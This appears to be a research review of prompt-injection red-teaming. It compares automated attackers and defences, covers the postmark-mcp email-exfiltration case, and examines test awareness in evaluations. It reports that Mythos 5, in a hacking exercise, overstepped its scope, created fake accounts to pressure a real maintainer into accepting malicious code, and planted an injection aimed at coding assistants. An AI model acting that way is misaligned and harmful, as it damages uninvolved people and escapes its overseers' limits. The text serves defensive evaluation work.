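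Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 read each text three times to identify the techniques it used, without telling the model which attacker or scenario the text came from. They normally counted a technique if the model found it in at least two readings. Across all their experiments, they labelled the first success in each of 3,171 broken scenarios, and these successes included only 2,485 distinct texts.

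AutoPI is an automated attacker in which a language model writes an attempt for every sub-technique in the catalogue, then reworks the attempts that fail. Another setting skips the catalogue and only reworks AgentDojo's standard text. The table compares both settings with two rival attackers on AgentDojo. The success rates are for equal amounts of computing, including any prior training of the attacker. The rivals' technique counts come from longer runs, which should have raised those counts.

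| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking the standard text | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI, but over 99% of its successes used the same technique, usually combined with others. Its developers had trained it to succeed as often as possible, and that kind of training doesn't reward trying something new once the attacker has found something that works.

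The comparison favours AutoPI in one respect, because the same catalogue guides its search and measures the result. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. They also measured, without using the catalogue, how much the texts differed. Over all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one measure and beat it on another, but AutoPI led on both in the scenarios where the standard text had failed. AutoPI's lead over Climbing the Hill looks solid, but its lead over PIMiner is much smaller than 31 against 22 suggests.

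The attacks had too few successes against a stronger model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to conclude much. The paper reports that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. The 20% comes from AutoPI breaking six of 97 scenarios, while Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke five each. The 50% comes from six successes against four on the 57 scenarios that a third rival, AutoDojo, could run. The standard text alone broke four of the 97 scenarios, and AutoDojo's four successes all came from a single text.

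#### What an average leaves out

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attacks of class $c$. If $C$ is the set of all classes and a test uses only some of them, $S$, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ \ge\ \min_{c \in C} R_c.$$

If a test leaves out the class of attack to which an agent is most vulnerable, the agent's worst result in the test will be better than its worst result across all classes. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the benchmarks that researchers usually use to test defences cover only two to four of the six classes.

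An attacker that can adapt won't necessarily find a model's weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough.

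Success rates and vulnerability counts can rank attackers and defences differently. In tests of ASPIRE, a system that counts distinct vulnerabilities, a search that kept improving whatever had worked reached a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new things reached 40.0% and found 81. ASPIRE's developers also tested three defences. One lowered the success rate most, but a different one removed the most vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that still worked.

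A low rate can also come from replaying attacks on a system they were not made for. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen and repeated each once after adding a defence to the agent. Between 2.6% and 8.3% succeeded again, depending on which of three defences they used. They call these rates a lower bound because AutoPI could not adapt its attacks to the defences. The defences also lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

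#### Training on more attacks

A repetitive set of attacks can also leave gaps in the next model's training. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered around two templates. The model became slightly worse at resisting a family of attacks absent from the training, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

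According to the same paper, Anthropic had a related problem with Opus 5.5. After being trained to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow hostile instructions in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. A benchmark with attacks only in tool results would have shown an improvement.

Developers should probably train models on varied attacks, but Damianakis and Psounis did not test this by training a model on AutoPI's own attacks. It is still unclear whether training on 31 techniques would produce a safer model than training on 21, and the answer may depend on whether real attackers use the extra ten.

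### Attacks found in use

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was secretly sending copies of its users' emails to an outsider. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had not published the package. The first 15 versions worked normally, but the next one added a hidden recipient to every message.

This fits the definition of tool squatting, and it resembles the tests in which a tool becomes malicious after the organisation has approved it. It differs from most experiments on tool choice because the agent had no alternative to choose if someone had installed only the impostor.

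The server's code added the extra recipient after the agent made its call, so the agent's trace would show an ordinary email to the right person. For any agent that used the new version, the attack success rate was effectively 100%, regardless of the model. The useful controls were outside the model, such as reviewing each update or monitoring what the server sent.

In a more recent case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the worst run,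 in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted a prompt injection meant for AI coding assistants. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The case is a documented attempt to inject instructions into a stranger's agent. It has the same basic form as the coding scenarios in Gray Swan's Arena, with hostile text in a code repository that an agent may read. No criminal was involved, so the case doesn't show what criminals usually do.

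This case adds the steps that must happen before an agent reads the text. GitHub suspended the first two accounts the model created. After posting its text from a third, the model had to keep checking for any sign that an agent had opened it. The maintainer had not replied to an earlier message from another outsider, and the model wrote in its notes that the agent might be inactive. These steps come before exposure, the first stage in the museum example, and the Arena's participants could skip them. Most of a real attacker's failures may come at this point, as they may have for Block's red team when its calendar invitations didn't work.

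The case also involved a person, as Operation Pale Fire did. The fake accounts were meant to influence the maintainer, and the injection targeted a coding assistant the maintainer might have been using. If the assistant had recommended the change, the maintainer might have found the fake accounts more convincing.

Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get many attempts, partly because they risk detection. An attacker's time is a weaker limit, because a model as persistent as Mythos 5 can keep trying for hours without a person. On Damianakis and Psounis's hardware, an AutoPI attempt took about 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time. If attempts take so little time, the main limit on an attacker is whether anyone notices the failures.

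### Models that recognise a test

A success rate from a test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two reasons its behaviour might differ. The model may conclude that its surroundings are simulated and that a harmful action will hurt nobody, in which case the test overstates how often it would do harm. It may also conclude that someone is testing its conduct and behave better than usual, so that the test understates the harm.

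After the July incident, researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. Each challenge gave the model an opportunity to attack uninvolved people. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to these people and checked its written reasoning for signs that it treated the scenario as a possible test.

Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much less often, with Opus 5 at 1%, Mythos 5.1 at 0.3% and Opus 5.5 at zero. The newer models were also far more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower rates of attempted delivery to better alignment, because greater awareness could also explain them. XenoSpectrum's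 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, but AISI claims only that its data can't separate the two explanations, not that awareness is the cause.

GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful on a real network, so the 32% can't serve as an estimate for real use. The result still has some value because the model's attacks went beyond its instructions.

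Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In a simulated replay of the incident, the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes in 16 places to make clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly, but it kept attacking in every run when they let it continue the task. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

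In all of these experiments, the models were the attackers in hacking challenges. None tested resistance to injection, so any lesson for goal injection is by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because an agent's owner wants it to recognise hostile text as an attack. A model that writes "this looks like a prompt-injection test" and ignores the text may well ignore a real attack for the same reasons. The score is misleading only if the model relied on something that real attacks lack, such as a mailbox with only five messages or a company with an implausible name.

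The effect can be estimated roughly. Suppose the model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, that attacks never succeed in those runs, and that the suspicion has nothing to do with how strong the attack is. If the overall success rate is $r$, the rate in the other runs is

$$\frac{r}{1-a}.$$

If an agent suspected a test in 80% of runs and every successful attack came from the other 20%, a measured success rate of 1% would mean a rate of 5% when the agent was unsuspecting. Suspicion also weakens a result of zero. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 5 recognised a test in the 129 browser scenarios, but if it hypothetically did so in half of them, only about 64 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, zero successes in 64 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the true rate.

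The evidence on how often Opus 5 suspects it is being tested is mixed in general. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, it voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5, for reasons Anthropic could not determine, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues found newer Anthropic models more suspicious than Mythos 5. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so how often a model suspects a test probably depends on the test as well as the model. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of suspicion. When Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity, it found cases where the model took account of a possible grader without mentioning one.

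A red team can record whether the agent mentioned a test in each run, and report the success rates with and without the runs where it did. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models afterwards what they thought the exercise was for. Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, but had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the two figures are best treated as a rough range for how often the model suspected a test of alignment.

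The red team should count an agent obeying an injection as a warning even if the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. OpenAI found that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while calling them a simulated persona.
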